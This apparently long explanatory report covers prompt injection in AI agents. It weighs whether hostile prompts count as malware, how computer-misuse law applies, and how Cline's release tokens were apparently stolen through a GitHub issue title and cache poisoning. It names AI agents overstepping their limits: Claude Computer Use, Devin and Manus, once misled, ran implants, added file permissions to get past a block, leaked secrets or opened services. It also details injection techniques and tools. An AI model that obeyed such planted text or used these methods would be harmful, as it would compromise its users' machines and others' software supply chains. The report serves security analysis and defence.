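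Brodt and colleagues object to "prompt injection" as a name for such attacks because it suggests a single, simple vulnerability. Defenders who see it that way may work only on keeping hostile text out, which nobody can do reliably, and neglect the later stages at which they could still stop an attack. David C recommends that developers stop thinking of prompt injection as code injection, while Brodt and colleagues compare the two and conclude that prompt injection can act as malware. Despite this disagreement, they all expect some injections to succeed and want designers to limit the consequences.

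The paper variously calls promptware a mechanism for delivering malware, a mechanism for executing malware and "prompt-initiated malware". These are different claims, because an email can deliver malware without being malware. If promptware is only a delivery mechanism, the researchers agree with those who call the prompt an exploit. They come close to saying so when they discuss attacks that end with the attacker's code running on the victim's machine, which is the hand-over in a two-stage attack. They write that this code may begin a new kill chain unrelated to the first.

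The definition is also very broad. A second version in the paper covers any input that manipulates a running model's behaviour and targets an application or its users, so the survey includes both a jailbreak that made chatbots produce harmful text and hidden words in an image that changed a model's answer. NIST's definition of malware, by contrast, requires damage to an information system. A chatbot that explains how to make a weapon may be dangerous, but it does not damage the computer or its data.

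The term "promptware" is most convincing for prompts that persist, spread or receive new commands without any conventional code. Researchers have shown that each of these is possible, though none of the 36 incidents in the survey covered more than five stages, and only two had command and control through prompts alone. "Exploit" is a clearer word for a hidden line that gets a coding agent to install a password stealer, because it leaves "malware" for the stealer itself, which a security team will have to find and remove separately.

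### Instruction files planted for an agent

Many coding agents load a file of standing instructions, often called AGENTS.md, from a project at the start of each session. Suppose an attacker adds a line directing the agent to upload saved credentials before every task. The project's owner uses this file to give instructions, so the agent hasn't mistaken data for instructions. The file remains on disk, takes effect in every session and is copied when other programmers copy the project. Antivirus companies would call a start-up script malware if it contained a command to do the same thing.

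In one demonstration surveyed by Brodt and colleagues, AgentHopper used code repositories to persist and to spread between AI coding assistants. In another, an attack on Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, arrived as a skill file in an ordinary word-processor format and led the agent to send out the user's files. Ox Security also found suspicious skills in its survey. Some contained hostile text, but none ran code on installation.

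A hostile instruction file still differs from a script, because the model may refuse the instruction and another agent may never open the file. But a script also fails on a machine without the right interpreter, and an attacker who has tested the instruction file on a popular agent can expect it to work on some of that agent's users. When software automatically loads a document as standing instructions, the document acts as a program, so it is reasonable to call a hostile one malware. The case is weaker for a line in a web page that an agent reads once, even though the wording could be identical.

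Whether a piece of text counts as an adversarial input or malware depends partly on where the text is and how the agent treats it. So a change to an instruction file deserves the same security review as a change to a script, even though the file contains only English.

### Scanning, patching and blame

An antivirus program can recognise a known malicious file from a fingerprint calculated from its contents. Attackers get around this by altering the file, but an altered password-stealing program still has to collect passwords and send them somewhere, and a scanner can look for that behaviour. A reworded prompt injection may share no phrases with the original, and the text does nothing observable until a model acts on it. David C is wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can rephrase a request in unlimited ways.

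Filters of this kind also flag harmless text. *Ignore Prior Instructions*, Khanna's article in the *Cornell Policy Review*, opens with a sentence telling any AI that reads it to drop its earlier instructions and admire the article. The sentence shows human readers what an injection looks like, but a filter that matched phrases would flag it, along with much of the research on the subject. The danger also depends on which model reads the text. A hidden request to forward someone's email has no effect on a model without access to email. A scanner that checks only the text can't determine which agents will read it or what they can do, whereas a password stealer is malicious wherever it is found.

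In a two-stage attack, a scanner may still be able to detect the malware when the agent downloads the package, because the package contains conventional code. This only helps if the scanner examines the package before the agent runs it.

Malware and adversarial inputs also differ in how fully vendors can repair the weaknesses they exploit. When a software company fixes the bug in its picture-display routine, the malformed invoice stops working for every customer who installs the update. Vendors also fix flaws in AI products, such as one in GitHub Copilot that let an injection run the attacker's code on the user's machine, listed in the public register of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-53773. But such a fix can block one way of reaching the machine through the model without making the model any less likely to follow injected instructions. Brodt and colleagues observe that particular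 jailbreaks tend to become less effective as vendors update their models and filters, while the underlying weakness persists.

David C therefore advises organisations to treat prompt injection as a risk that will remain after they have taken every precaution. He suggests that a system that can't tolerate that risk may be a poor place to use a language model. He also notes that SQL injection took about a decade of breaches to become rare, even though it had a complete remedy.

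Ending the conversation may not be enough to clean up after an injection. If the text came from a shared document, the application may retrieve it again, and if the agent saved it to long-term memory, it will affect every later session. Cleanup therefore requires finding each copy. If the agent has already installed a conventional payload, that program must be removed separately, because deleting the prompt does not affect it.

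Hardy's question about blame has no simple answer here. The attacker is responsible but often out of reach. The user may only have asked for a summary. The model's developer released a product with a known and probably permanent weakness. Hardy's account suggests blaming the decision to widen the compiler's permissions, since its code had done no harm before then. For an agent, this would be a company's decision to connect a model that reads strangers' emails to a tool that can send email, or a programmer's decision to let a coding agent run commands without approval. Calling the hostile text malware can obscure these decisions by making the incident sound like an infection from outside.

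### Computer-misuse law

Courts may not need to decide whether a prompt is malware. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA, 18 U.S.C. § 1030), makes it an offence to knowingly cause the transmission of "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damage a protected computer without authorisation. Courts have read "protected computer" to include practically any machine on the internet.

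Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (2024), argue that a prompt fits the plain meaning of these words. They cite a federal court that read the words to cover anything a person can send to a computer to make it do something. In 2008, Boston's transit authority tried to stop students from giving a talk on how to ride the subway free. The judge suggested at a hearing that "information" in this list has a narrower, technical meaning, comparable to code, but the parties settled, so there was no written ruling. Albert and colleagues add that a defendant could raise a constitutional free speech defense, which courts may take more seriously for an English sentence than for a program.

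The requirement of damage could matter more. The statute defines damage as impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. It omits confidentiality, which NIST's definition of malware includes. According to Albert and colleagues, courts have generally held that disclosing information is not damage by itself. An injection that gets an agent to forward private email may therefore fall outside this offence, even though it takes private information as spyware does. A two-stage attack that ends in ransomware would easily meet the requirement. One that ends in a password stealer might also meet it, because a federal appeals court has counted any transmission that "weakens a sound computer system" as damage.

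The CFAA also makes it an offence to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or beyond one's authorisation, and obtain information. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court compared authorisation to a gate that is either up or down. Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, argues that someone who uses a prompt to get past a restriction in an AI system has passed a closed gate, much like someone who uses SQL injection. Kilovaty writes mainly about people who manipulate a chatbot directly, and acknowledges that a court might regard a model's restrictions as a "speed bump" rather than a real barrier. Albert and colleagues find the question open for people who already have permission to use the model. They compare such a person to a thief who stays outside a house, talks through the closed door and tricks the occupant into revealing a secret.

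Indirect injection is harder to fit into this offence because the attacker may never interact directly with the victim's computer. The agent retrieves the hostile text itself, using the victim's valid permissions, and the victim doesn't intend any intrusion. Albert and colleagues consider liability for unauthorised access much less likely in such cases, though they think one can reasonably argue that both direct and indirect injection can violate the CFAA. Khanna sees a gap in the law and proposes that Congress extend "exceeds authorized access" to cases where an attacker makes an authorised system act outside its user's aims. Khanna's article is a student's policy proposal, but it describes the same main difficulty with the access offence as Albert and colleagues do.

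A recent appeal addressed who accesses a computer when an AI agent acts for a user. Amazon had sued the AI company Perplexity, whose browser assistant shopped on Amazon's site for customers. On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted an order against Perplexity. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judges held that the user had probably accessed Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act refers to access by a person, not a software tool. Applied mechanically to an injection, this reasoning would make the victim the one who gained access. But unlike the shoppers, the victim did not ask for what the assistant did. The ruling was also preliminary and depended on how Perplexity's product worked. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) quotes the court as saying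 it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI".

In an ongoing Massachusetts case about direct injection, the medical search company OpenEvidence has accused its rival Doximity of posing as doctors and using prompt injection to extract the workings of OpenEvidence's system, according to *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection* on Legal.io. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence, Doximity Advance Dispute Over AI Platform Access* reports that a federal judge has allowed the computer-fraud claim to proceed. That decision doesn't establish that the prompts were illegal, and the alleged impersonation could matter as much as the prompts.

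British law seems better suited to indirect injection. Under section 1 of the UK Parliament's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function, intending to secure access to a program or data and knowing that the access is unauthorised. Section 3 covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer, and expressly includes causing an act to be done. An attacker who plants instructions for someone else's agent appears to fit this wording even if they never connected to the victim's machine. Section 3A makes it an offence to make or supply an article for use in these crimes. An "article" includes any program or data in electronic form, which on its face covers a text file of hostile instructions as readily as a password stealer, if the person who made it had the necessary intent.

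The American statute, the CFAA, allows civil suits against violators but rules out claims under it for the negligent design of hardware or software, so it offers little help to victims who want compensation from the company behind an agent. Khanna proposes a separate duty of care that would require companies that deploy agents to take reasonable precautions against indirect injection. He cites the clothing company Guess, which in 2003 settled Federal Trade Commission charges that it had failed to protect customers' data from SQL injection. Guess could have prevented that attack completely, but no precaution is certain to stop indirect injection, so a court applying the same duty to a company that deploys an agent would have to decide which precautions are reasonable.

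## How a misled model starts the second stage

Hostile text can mislead a model, but the harm to a computer starts when other software acts on the model's output. In October 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated the whole sequence on Claude Computer Use, an experimental Anthropic agent that operates a computer by looking at screenshots, clicking and running commands. Anthropic had released it a few days earlier, and its documentation warned of the risk.

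### From a web page to a running program

Rehberger prepared a web page and an implant, a program that gives someone remote control of the machine it runs on. He made the implant with Sliver, a conventional tool that security testers use to imitate attackers. *ZombAIs*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes what happened when Claude visited the page.

1. Untrusted content entered the context. Claude opened the page in a browser and received a screenshot of it. The page contained a short instruction to download a "support tool" and start it, with a link to the implant.
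2. The model produced a tool call, which specified a click on the link.
3. The harness carried out the tool call, and the browser saved the implant. Claude could not find the file at first, so steps 2 and 3 repeated while it searched for the file, gave it permission to run and launched it.
4. Something outside the model began to run. The implant connected to Rehberger's server, and he could then enter commands on the machine himself.

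After step 4, Rehberger no longer needed the model. The implant would have worked the same way if a person had clicked the link.

Rehberger's first attempts relied on Claude fetching the file with a command, but Claude refused because the address was untrusted. He then tried the kind of request that tricks ordinary computer users, and it worked.

In 2025 Rehberger did much the same to Devin, a coding agent made by the company Cognition. Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection* describes how he asked Devin to investigate a bug report on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. The report mentioned a support tool that might help, and Devin followed the link to Rehberger's site, where further instructions led it to download an implant. When Devin tried to run the file, the operating system blocked it because the file lacked the necessary permission.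 Devin then added the permission and ran the file.

An ordinary exploit usually fails if it runs into an error its author did not expect. But an agent's job includes working around errors, so a misled agent also works around errors that block the attack.

Devin sometimes cancelled the implant soon after starting it, so Rehberger had his server send commands as soon as the implant connected. He found that cancelling could come too late, because an attacker could extract secrets from the machine within milliseconds and use the same moment to install something more lasting.

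### The conditions for a hand-over

A misled model can start the second stage only if its agent reads outside content, has a tool that can reach something useful to the attacker, and has permission to use that tool. There must also be no check that stops the tool call in time. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the second stage.

Devin met all of these conditions. It read bug reports written by other people, and it could run commands and browse the web. Embrace The Red's *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means* reports that Devin had unrestricted internet access by default. Users could also give it tasks through the workplace chat service Slack and leave it to work with little or no supervision.

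A tool can do more than its purpose suggests. Devin had a tool that opened a port, a numbered connection point on its machine, to the public internet so that users could try out a website the agent had built. Embrace The Red's *AI Kill Chain in Action* explains that an attacker could use an injection to make Devin publish private files or services with the same tool, without human approval. Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* describes a similar weakness in Manus, a general-purpose agent. Rehberger misled Manus into opening its internal code editor to the internet and disclosing the address and password. An attacker in such a case needs no malware, because the editor is a legitimate program that gives anyone who logs in control of the machine.

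An agent's permissions limit what it can do when it starts the second stage, but the malware may then gain further permissions. In an incident that the security company Field Effect detected on 23 April 2026, malware started by a coding agent showed the user a fake system message asking for the account password. It then used the password to run commands with higher privileges.

Some products have a check that doesn't work as intended. Salesforce's Agentforce, for example, trusted a list of approved web domains, but an attacker could buy an expired domain on the list for $5 and have customer records sent there. Brodt and colleagues include this attack, called ForcedLeak, in their survey.

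A check can also come too late, as a separate flaw in Manus showed in 2026. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that researchers at Salt Labs connected Manus to Gmail and sent it an email with hidden instructions. Manus flagged the email as malicious, but the researchers concluded that it had started to follow the instructions before a security mechanism interrupted it. They then tried disguising the content, and succeeded with a harmless JavaScript statement written in a notation that uses only a few different characters. Manus appeared to be decoding the text to display it, but in doing so it ran the code on a server, and it warned the user only afterwards.

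Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme, and the attack no longer works. The researchers ran only a basic statement, so the test doesn't show how much damage an attacker could have done inside Manus's environment. It does show a problem for any safeguard that relies on reading the content, because Manus had to decode the text to find out what it was, and decoding the text also ran it.

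Brodt and colleagues cite three preconditions for data theft, which Simon Willison named the "lethal trifecta": exposure to untrusted input, access to sensitive data and a way to communicate externally. The list leaves out permissions and checks, but it is a quick way to identify an agent that an attacker could use to steal data.

### Code that the model never reads

A model might refuse to run a program if it could see that the program steals passwords, but in many attacks the hostile code never enters the model's context. Claude Computer Use saw a link and a file name but never examined the implant, which was a compiled program.

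Installing a package hides even more. Many JavaScript programmers use npm, which downloads a package along with any others it depends on. A package can include scripts that npm runs during installation, for instance to prepare a component for the user's machine. For years npm ran these scripts automatically, even those from packages several steps removed from the one the programmer requested. A coding agent's tool call would contain only a package name. A hostile script would run while the harness carried out the call, and the model would receive only the installer's messages afterwards.

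GitHub, which maintains npm, called install scripts the "single largest code-execution surface in the npm ecosystem", according to The Hacker News' *GitHub to Disable npm Install Scripts by Default* (2026). GitHub announced in *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) that npm v12 would block scripts from dependencies unless the project explicitly allowed them. It was released on 8 July 2026, sixteen years into npm's history, according to Stephane Robert's blog. The rival tool pnpm had made the same change in January 2025.

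The new default removes an easy route for attackers, but a package's main code can still run when a program loads it. An agent that can edit the project might also be misled into allowing the script.

Hostile code can even pass through the context without the model being able to judge it. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, encoded a remote-control program in Base64, which represents any file as a string of ordinary characters. They added instructions to decode the string and run the result in the background, plus a message to persuade the model to do this while finishing the user's task. They tested 18 models in agents that could use a command terminal, and delivered the attack in three ways:

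| Where the instructions came from | Models that ran the program |
|---|---|
| The user's own prompt | 94.4% |
| A poisoned document that the agent retrieved | 83.3% |
| Another agent in the same system | 100% |

Some models rejected the instructions in a document but followed the same ones when another agent passed them on. The researchers think the models treated fellow agents as trustworthy. In preliminary tests, replacing the encoded program with one that only used up the machine's computing resources did not noticeably change the agents' behaviour, which suggests that the models were not responding to what the program did. The percentages count models that could be compromised, so they don't show how often a single attempt succeeds. The models date from July 2025 or earlier.

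Newer safeguards have not removed the problem. Anthropic relies on auto mode, the default setting in its coding agent Claude Code, to protect users. Willison (2026) describes an attack by Rehberger on this mode, in which the agent ran a program that appeared harmless but loaded a hostile file the agent had not detected. The attack reportedly worked in 80% of attempts.

### Code execution and stolen credentials

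Brodt and colleagues consider running the attacker's code the most serious outcome because it can deliver almost any kind of malware, including ransomware. In the incident that Field Effect investigated, a coding agent in the programming tool Cursor downloaded and ran AMOS Stealer, a known password stealer for Apple computers. The malware collected passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallet data, and uploaded them less than two minutes after the first malicious download. It then installed an implant disguised as part of the operating system.

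The first stage differed from Rehberger's attacks because the attackers seem to have deceived the person operating the agent. The company linked the download site to a campaign of fake troubleshooting guides for Claude Code. The incident therefore provides little evidence about how easily a model can be misled, but the hand-over to the second stage was the same. All the malicious commands ran through the agent's session, where they were hard to distinguish from normal work because coding agents regularly download scripts and open many files in quick succession.

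An attacker who wants credentials may not need to run a new program on the victim's machine. Devin kept users' secrets in environment variables, named values that programs on the machine can read. Rehberger used a bug report to make Devin send these values to an outside server with an ordinary command. In other tests, Devin put them in a web address and opened it in its browser, or pasted Slack and Jira access tokens into a third-party website. Embrace The Red also describes an injection that made Devin include an image in its answer, with the secrets in the image's address. When the chat window tried to load the image, it sent the secrets to the attacker's server.

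The second stage begins when the attacker uses the credentials, perhaps from another computer and long after the agent has finished. To stop this, the victim has to cancel the credentials.

Access to a user's email can let an attacker sign in to the user's accounts without a password. Cyber Security News (2026) reports on attacks by Zenity Labs that used a misled browser agent to take over accounts. Claude.ai lets users sign in with an emailed link that contains a single-use code. An attacker who got the agent to read the email could extract the code and use it to sign in as the victim. The account might give access to the victim's files and to connected services such as Google Drive, Slack and GitHub.

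### Poisoned software and web applications

A coding agent can also pass an attack on to people who have never used the agent. The survey by Brodt and colleagues includes a demonstration of this by the security company Trail of Bits. Instructions in a GitHub issue led GitHub Copilot to insert a backdoor into a software project, and the change was subtle enough to pass human code review. Anyone who then installed the software would have received the backdoor from a source they trusted.

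A misled agent can start a software supply-chain attack, in which the attacker tampers with a product before it reaches its users. The agent may alter the product's code or expose the credentials that developers use to publish it, as happened with the coding tool Cline. The victims' machines don't need to run a language model.

In a web application, a misled model can start the second stage without a formal tool call, because other software may act on its ordinary answer. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu, 2025) gives the example of a flaw in the DeepSeek chatbot. The injected text contained an encoded string and an instruction to decode it, and the decoded answer was web page code with a script inside. DeepSeek's website displayed the answer without making the script harmless, so the user's browser ran it, and the script could read the token that kept the user logged in.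 This is cross-site scripting, an old attack in which a website delivers an attacker's script to a visitor. Brodt and colleagues classify the DeepSeek case as a direct injection, so an attacker would have needed to get the text into the victim's own prompt.

Databases are at risk when a model writes the queries. Parameterised queries don't help if the model writes the whole command, because an injection can then influence the command's structure. McHugh and colleagues describe injected requests that got models to write queries for data the user had no right to see.

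Trend Micro's *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* shows a more destructive version, in which an attack through an agent replaced every email address in a customer table with text encrypted under the attacker's key. The result resembles ransomware, but a normal database function did the encryption. The company also warns that agents can make old vulnerabilities reachable. A known bug in an internal system may have seemed harmless for years because outsiders couldn't send input to it, but an agent that reads outside text and connects to that system can pass their input along.

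McHugh and colleagues argue that such combined attacks systematically evade traditional security controls, but they acknowledge that few studies have measured how often the attacks succeed in practice. They work for Preamble, which has a patent on defences against prompt injection. The DeepSeek flaw, however, had a traditional remedy. Websites have long been able to display untrusted text without running scripts in it, and the developers needed to treat the model's output as untrusted too.

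### How small probabilities add up

An injection that rarely works can still be dangerous if agents encounter it often enough. Let p be the probability that an injection succeeds in misleading the model, and r the probability that the resulting action then starts the second stage. A single exposure starts the second stage with probability pr, the product of the two. It fails to do so with probability 1 − pr. If n exposures are independent, the probability that all of them fail is (1 − pr)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one second stage is:

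1 − (1 − pr)ⁿ

The values in this table are only illustrative.

| p | r | 100 exposures | 1,000 exposures | 10,000 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 39% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the first row, the model resists 99% of injections, but the attacker is still almost certain to succeed at least once in 1,000 exposures. Cutting p tenfold lowers the chance to 39%, but reaching ten times as many agents raises it back to 99%. To keep the chance below 1% over 1,000 exposures, pr would have to be about 500 times lower than in the first row.

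Reducing r has the same mathematical effect as reducing p. But nobody knows how to make p zero, while some designs can bring r close to zero for particular actions, most simply by withholding a tool.

Test results don't always separate the two probabilities. *WASP*, a benchmark for web-browsing agents, found that attacks partially succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but the agents often struggled to complete the attacker's goal. So p was high, but r was much lower because the agents lacked the skill. That protection weakens as agents become more capable.

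*Render Before Reading* (2026) used AgentDojo and counted an attack as successful only if the agent completed the exact goal with the right details. A transfer to the wrong account therefore counts as a failed attack, though the victim still loses the money. The same tests show how much an agent's instructions can matter. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero under its default prompt, but it often put off financial requests that lacked detail. To reduce this, the researchers added a prompt telling it that it had enough information to act and should not ask for clarification. An operator who wants an agent to work unattended may well write a similar prompt.

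The number of exposures, n, counts only encounters with hostile text. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on only about one web address in 100,000, so an agent that opened pages at random would rarely encounter one. But attackers can put their text where agents are sure to look, such as a popular project's bug reports or a company's inbox.

The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the calculation. Suppose an attacker sends the same text to 1,000 agents that all run the same model, and the text has a 1% chance of misleading all of them and otherwise misleads none. Each agent still has a 1% chance of being misled, but the chance of at least one second stage falls from 99% to about 1%. The average number of second stages is still five, but if the text works, it starts the second stage on about 500 machines at once.

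Real attacks probably fall between these extremes. Embrace The Red's *ZombAI Exploit with OpenHands* reports that the exact text Rehberger had used against Claude Computer Use also worked on OpenHands, a different agent, so even switching products may not make exposures independent. But models usually choose their output partly at random, so one agent may resist a text that misleads an identical agent a minute later.

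One exposure can also change the chance that later ones succeed. Attackers who see an injection fail can rewrite it, which raises p for the next attempt, and text saved to an agent's memory can affect every later session. A successful attack that defenders notice may make later attacks less likely to succeed, because defenders can remove the text or fix the product. When a misled agent alters a software package, this is still one success in the formula, however many people install the package.

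## A complete two-stage attack: the Cline package, 2025 to 2026

On 17 February 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source coding agent, on npm. It installed a second AI agent, OpenClaw, that Cline's users had not asked for. The publisher had used a publishing token, a credential that lets software release new versions without a person logging in. Cline had exposed this token by letting a model read strangers' bug reports and run commands.

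### A bug sorter with a shell

Users file bug reports and requests for Cline on GitHub as "issues". On 21 December 2025 Cline's developers added a workflow, a series of automated steps that GitHub ran on a temporary machine each time someone filed an issue. The workflow asked Claude Opus 4.5 to analyse the issue and write a first response.

Saoud Rizwan of Cline describes the mistake in *Post-mortem* (2026). One setting let any GitHub user start the workflow by opening an issue, and another let Claude run commands in a shell. Rizwan calls this combination "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". The workflow also copied each issue's title directly into Claude's prompt.

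Many projects use similar automation. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GitHub search in September 2026 found about 30,300 workflow files that referred to the same Anthropic software that Cline had used. The count doesn't show how many of those files have Cline's settings.

### From an issue title to outside code

The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw within days and later described it in *Clinejection* (2026). An attacker could write an issue title claiming that Claude had to install a helper package before it could deal with the issue. In the same title, the attacker would tell Claude to continue sorting afterwards.

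The package address given to Claude could include the name of Cline's own project, even though an outsider had written the code. Anyone on GitHub can make a fork, a personal copy of a project, and change the code in it. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that GitHub also makes those changes available through the original project's address, even after someone deletes the fork.

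The package contained an install script, so the hand-over came when Claude issued the tool call to install it. npm would then run the attacker's code on the workflow's machine before Claude could inspect it.

### From the cache to the publishing tokens

The workflow on that machine could read Cline's code and write to issues, but it couldn't change the code. The only secret the attacker could get directly was Cline's key for Anthropic's models. The attacker still had to reach the workflow that published Cline's releases.

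The two workflows shared a cache, where GitHub keeps files such as downloaded packages so that workflows don't have to fetch them again. Any workflow on a project's main branch can read and write this cache, even if its developers never set it up to do so. Cline's nightly workflow, which published a test version at about 2 a.m. UTC, loaded packages from it. An attacker in the bug-sorting workflow could therefore leave altered packages for the nightly workflow to use.

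No workflow can overwrite an existing cache entry, and the bug-sorting workflow didn't have permission to delete one. But when a project's cache exceeds 10 GB, GitHub deletes the least recently used entries. An attacker could fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the genuine packages, then save altered ones under the same labels. Khan notes that GitHub used to delete the excess only once every 24 hours. In November 2025 it began deleting entries immediately, which made the attack much easier. Khan had already published a tool, Cacheract, that automated the whole procedure.

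The next nightly run would load the altered packages and execute the attacker's code with access to three publishing tokens, one each for npm, the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX. The last two distribute extensions for code editors. The workflow was a confused deputy even though it contained no language model, because it had authority to publish and ran whatever the cache supplied.

These tokens also worked for full releases. The two marketplaces tie a token to a publisher, so a token for Cline's test extension could also publish the main one. On npm, Cline used the same package for nightly and full releases. The workflow for full releases did not use the cache, but this gave little protection because an attacker could get equivalent tokens from the nightly workflow.

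### What Khan reproduced

Khan tested the first part of this chain on a copy of Cline's repository, using his own Anthropic key. He changed the workflow slightly to record more detail. Claude installed the package and ran its script in every attempt, though Khan doesn't say how many he made. In a later statement quoted by Briefly's *AI coding assistant Cline compromised, installs OpenClaw*, Khan said he had not conducted overt testing on Cline's own repository.

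The experiment shows that a stranger's issue title could get code running under Cline's settings. Khan did not demonstrate the cache technique or the token theft on Cline, but he had used the same cache technique successfully on other projects, which makes the rest of the chain plausible.

The result also depends on the wording of the title. When Isbarov and colleagues attacked live GitHub workflows, three other Claude models resisted all four attacks placed in the text of issues or proposed code changes. At least one of these attacks asked for a credential, a more suspicious request than installing a helper package. The researchers ran each attack only five times, so even zero successes are compatible with a success rate of up to 43%.

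### From the first report to the release

| Date (times in UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the bug-sorting workflow. |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. |
| 8 January to 7 February | Khan tries three more times to reach Cline and gets only a ticket number. |
| 28 January | An unknown account opens an issue with an injection in its title. |
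| 31 January to 3 February | Cline's nightly workflow fails in an unusual way. |
| 9 February | Khan publishes the flaw. Cline removes the workflow within 30 minutes and begins replacing its tokens. |
| 10 February | Someone emails Khan anonymously, claiming to have working Cline tokens. Khan tells Cline. |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked all the old tokens. |
| 17 February, 11:26 | Someone publishes Cline 2.3.0 with the old npm token. |
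| 17 February, 19:23 to 19:30 | Cline publishes a clean version, 2.4.0, and marks 2.3.0 as deprecated. It also revokes the token that day. |

Cline had deleted the wrong npm token on 9 February. According to Rizwan, staff then checked a management page on npm, which showed no active tokens because it didn't list the exposed one. Trying to use the old token would have revealed the mistake. The anonymous email gave Cline another chance to find the mistake, but Cline treated the replacement as complete. It later acknowledged to Khan that it should have investigated more carefully.

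The security company StepSecurity flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared. StepSecurity's *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports approximately 4,000 downloads, which fits the package's usual traffic. *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) gives 418,545 downloads for the 30 days up to the attack, an average of about 4,650 every eight hours.

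Download counts can include automated builds, security scanners and repeat downloads by the same person, so they can exceed the number of machines compromised. Some coverage counted every download as a compromised machine, as in the headline *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), which LWN passed on from another site. The Hacker News reports that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, so some people did install the release.

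### How the intruder probably got the token

The security researcher Michael Bargury recovered the deleted issue of 28 January from a public archive of GitHub activity. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), he describes an account whose name imitated that of GitHub's automation account, with one letter changed. The impostor account forked Cline's project, opened the issue 12 minutes later and closed it after about five minutes, changing the title to "user error". The original title contained an instruction for Claude to install a package from the fork, and the package's install script would have fetched and run another script.

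Khan confirmed to Bargury that his test copy of the repository had been public "until recently". Anyone could have read the injections he tried there in early January, and the title of the intruder's issue closely resembled them. Khan and Bargury both conclude that the intruder found the method in the test copy. The issue appeared 12 days before Khan's public disclosure, so the disclosure didn't prompt it. Snyk wrote that an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after the disclosure, but by then Cline had removed the vulnerable workflow and only the token still worked.

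Khan also found evidence that someone tampered with the cache. In some nightly runs, a routine clean-up step had failed without any output, which rarely happens in a legitimate run and is a known sign of Cacheract. In at least one run, the cache entry apparently lacked the packages it should have contained.

The rest of the route is inferred. The intruder deleted the script that the package would have fetched, and Bargury could not recover it. The accounts by Khan, Bargury and Rizwan include no log showing that Claude followed the instructions in this title or that a token left the nightly workflow. Bargury found an internet address that the account had used to receive data, but dates its use to 26 January, two days before the Cline issue, so it is evidence of the account's methods but not of what the account took from Cline.

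Bargury worked with Raptor, an AI investigation tool built on Claude Code, and published the sessions. mbgsec's *Claude Code transcript* (2026) shows the user asking whether an address the tool had attributed to the intruder was an example from Khan's blog. The tool then rechecked its evidence and found two different addresses.

Bargury's report also dates the compromise of the tokens to 03:51 UTC, when the account opened the issue. This is too early if the intruder used the cache. That night's scheduled release had already run, so the first opportunity to steal the tokens would normally have come about 22 hours later.

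Rizwan describes the route through the cache as something an attacker "could" do and doesn't say how the third party got the token. On 9 February, Khan called the workflow the most obvious way in but said it was unclear whether the intruder had used it. After the release, he said more firmly that the person who copied his test had obtained the credentials. This is the most likely explanation, since that person tried the right attack and signs of cache tampering followed within days. But the methods were public, so a second intruder could have taken the token, or the first could have passed it on.

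The motive is uncertain too. Bargury thinks the intruder was probably a bug hunter giving a demonstration, partly because the same account had just probed a test project that the software company New Relic had set up for bug hunters.

### A legitimate program that users had not asked for

Version 2.3.0 differed from the previous release only in its version number and one added line, which made npm also install the latest version of OpenClaw. Cline's main program was byte-for-byte identical. OpenClaw is a popular open-source agent that people install to carry out tasks on their computers, and it can run commands and access files. The intruder had it installed without the users' consent.

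Rizwan states, "No malicious code was delivered." The vulnerability database OSV nevertheless lists the release in *MAL-2026-1380* (2026) under the heading "Malicious code in cline (npm)" and classifies it as embedded malicious code. The entry also reproduces Cline's advisory, which describes OpenClaw as non-malicious. OSV lists the advisory separately as *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), with a summary that refers to an "unauthorized npm publish".

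Rizwan is judging OpenClaw, while the malware entry covers the altered Cline package that installed it. OpenClaw isn't malware, because nobody wrote it to do unauthorised harm. The line added to the package is closer to malware, because its only purpose was to change people's machines without their permission, and NIST's definition includes damage to a system's integrity. A warning about the package is useful whatever it installs, since users need to know that an intruder published it.

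Rizwan's statement concerns only what reached users. If the intruder did take the token through the cache, code that was malicious in the ordinary sense ran inside Cline's release process earlier in the same attack.

Security companies disagreed about how dangerous the installation was. Likhith calls OpenClaw a particularly dangerous payload because it sets up a background service that survives restarts and can run commands. Plate, of the security company Endor Labs, replies that the altered release neither installed nor started this service, and thinks the attack looked more like a prank. Plate's account fits the evidence better, since the line added to the release only installed the package. Likhith also mentions a serious flaw in older versions of OpenClaw, but the added line requested the latest version.

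The impact was low because of the payload the intruder chose. The same line could have installed a password stealer without any change to the earlier steps of the attack.

### Where the chain could have been cut

| Weak point | What would have cut the chain | What Cline did |
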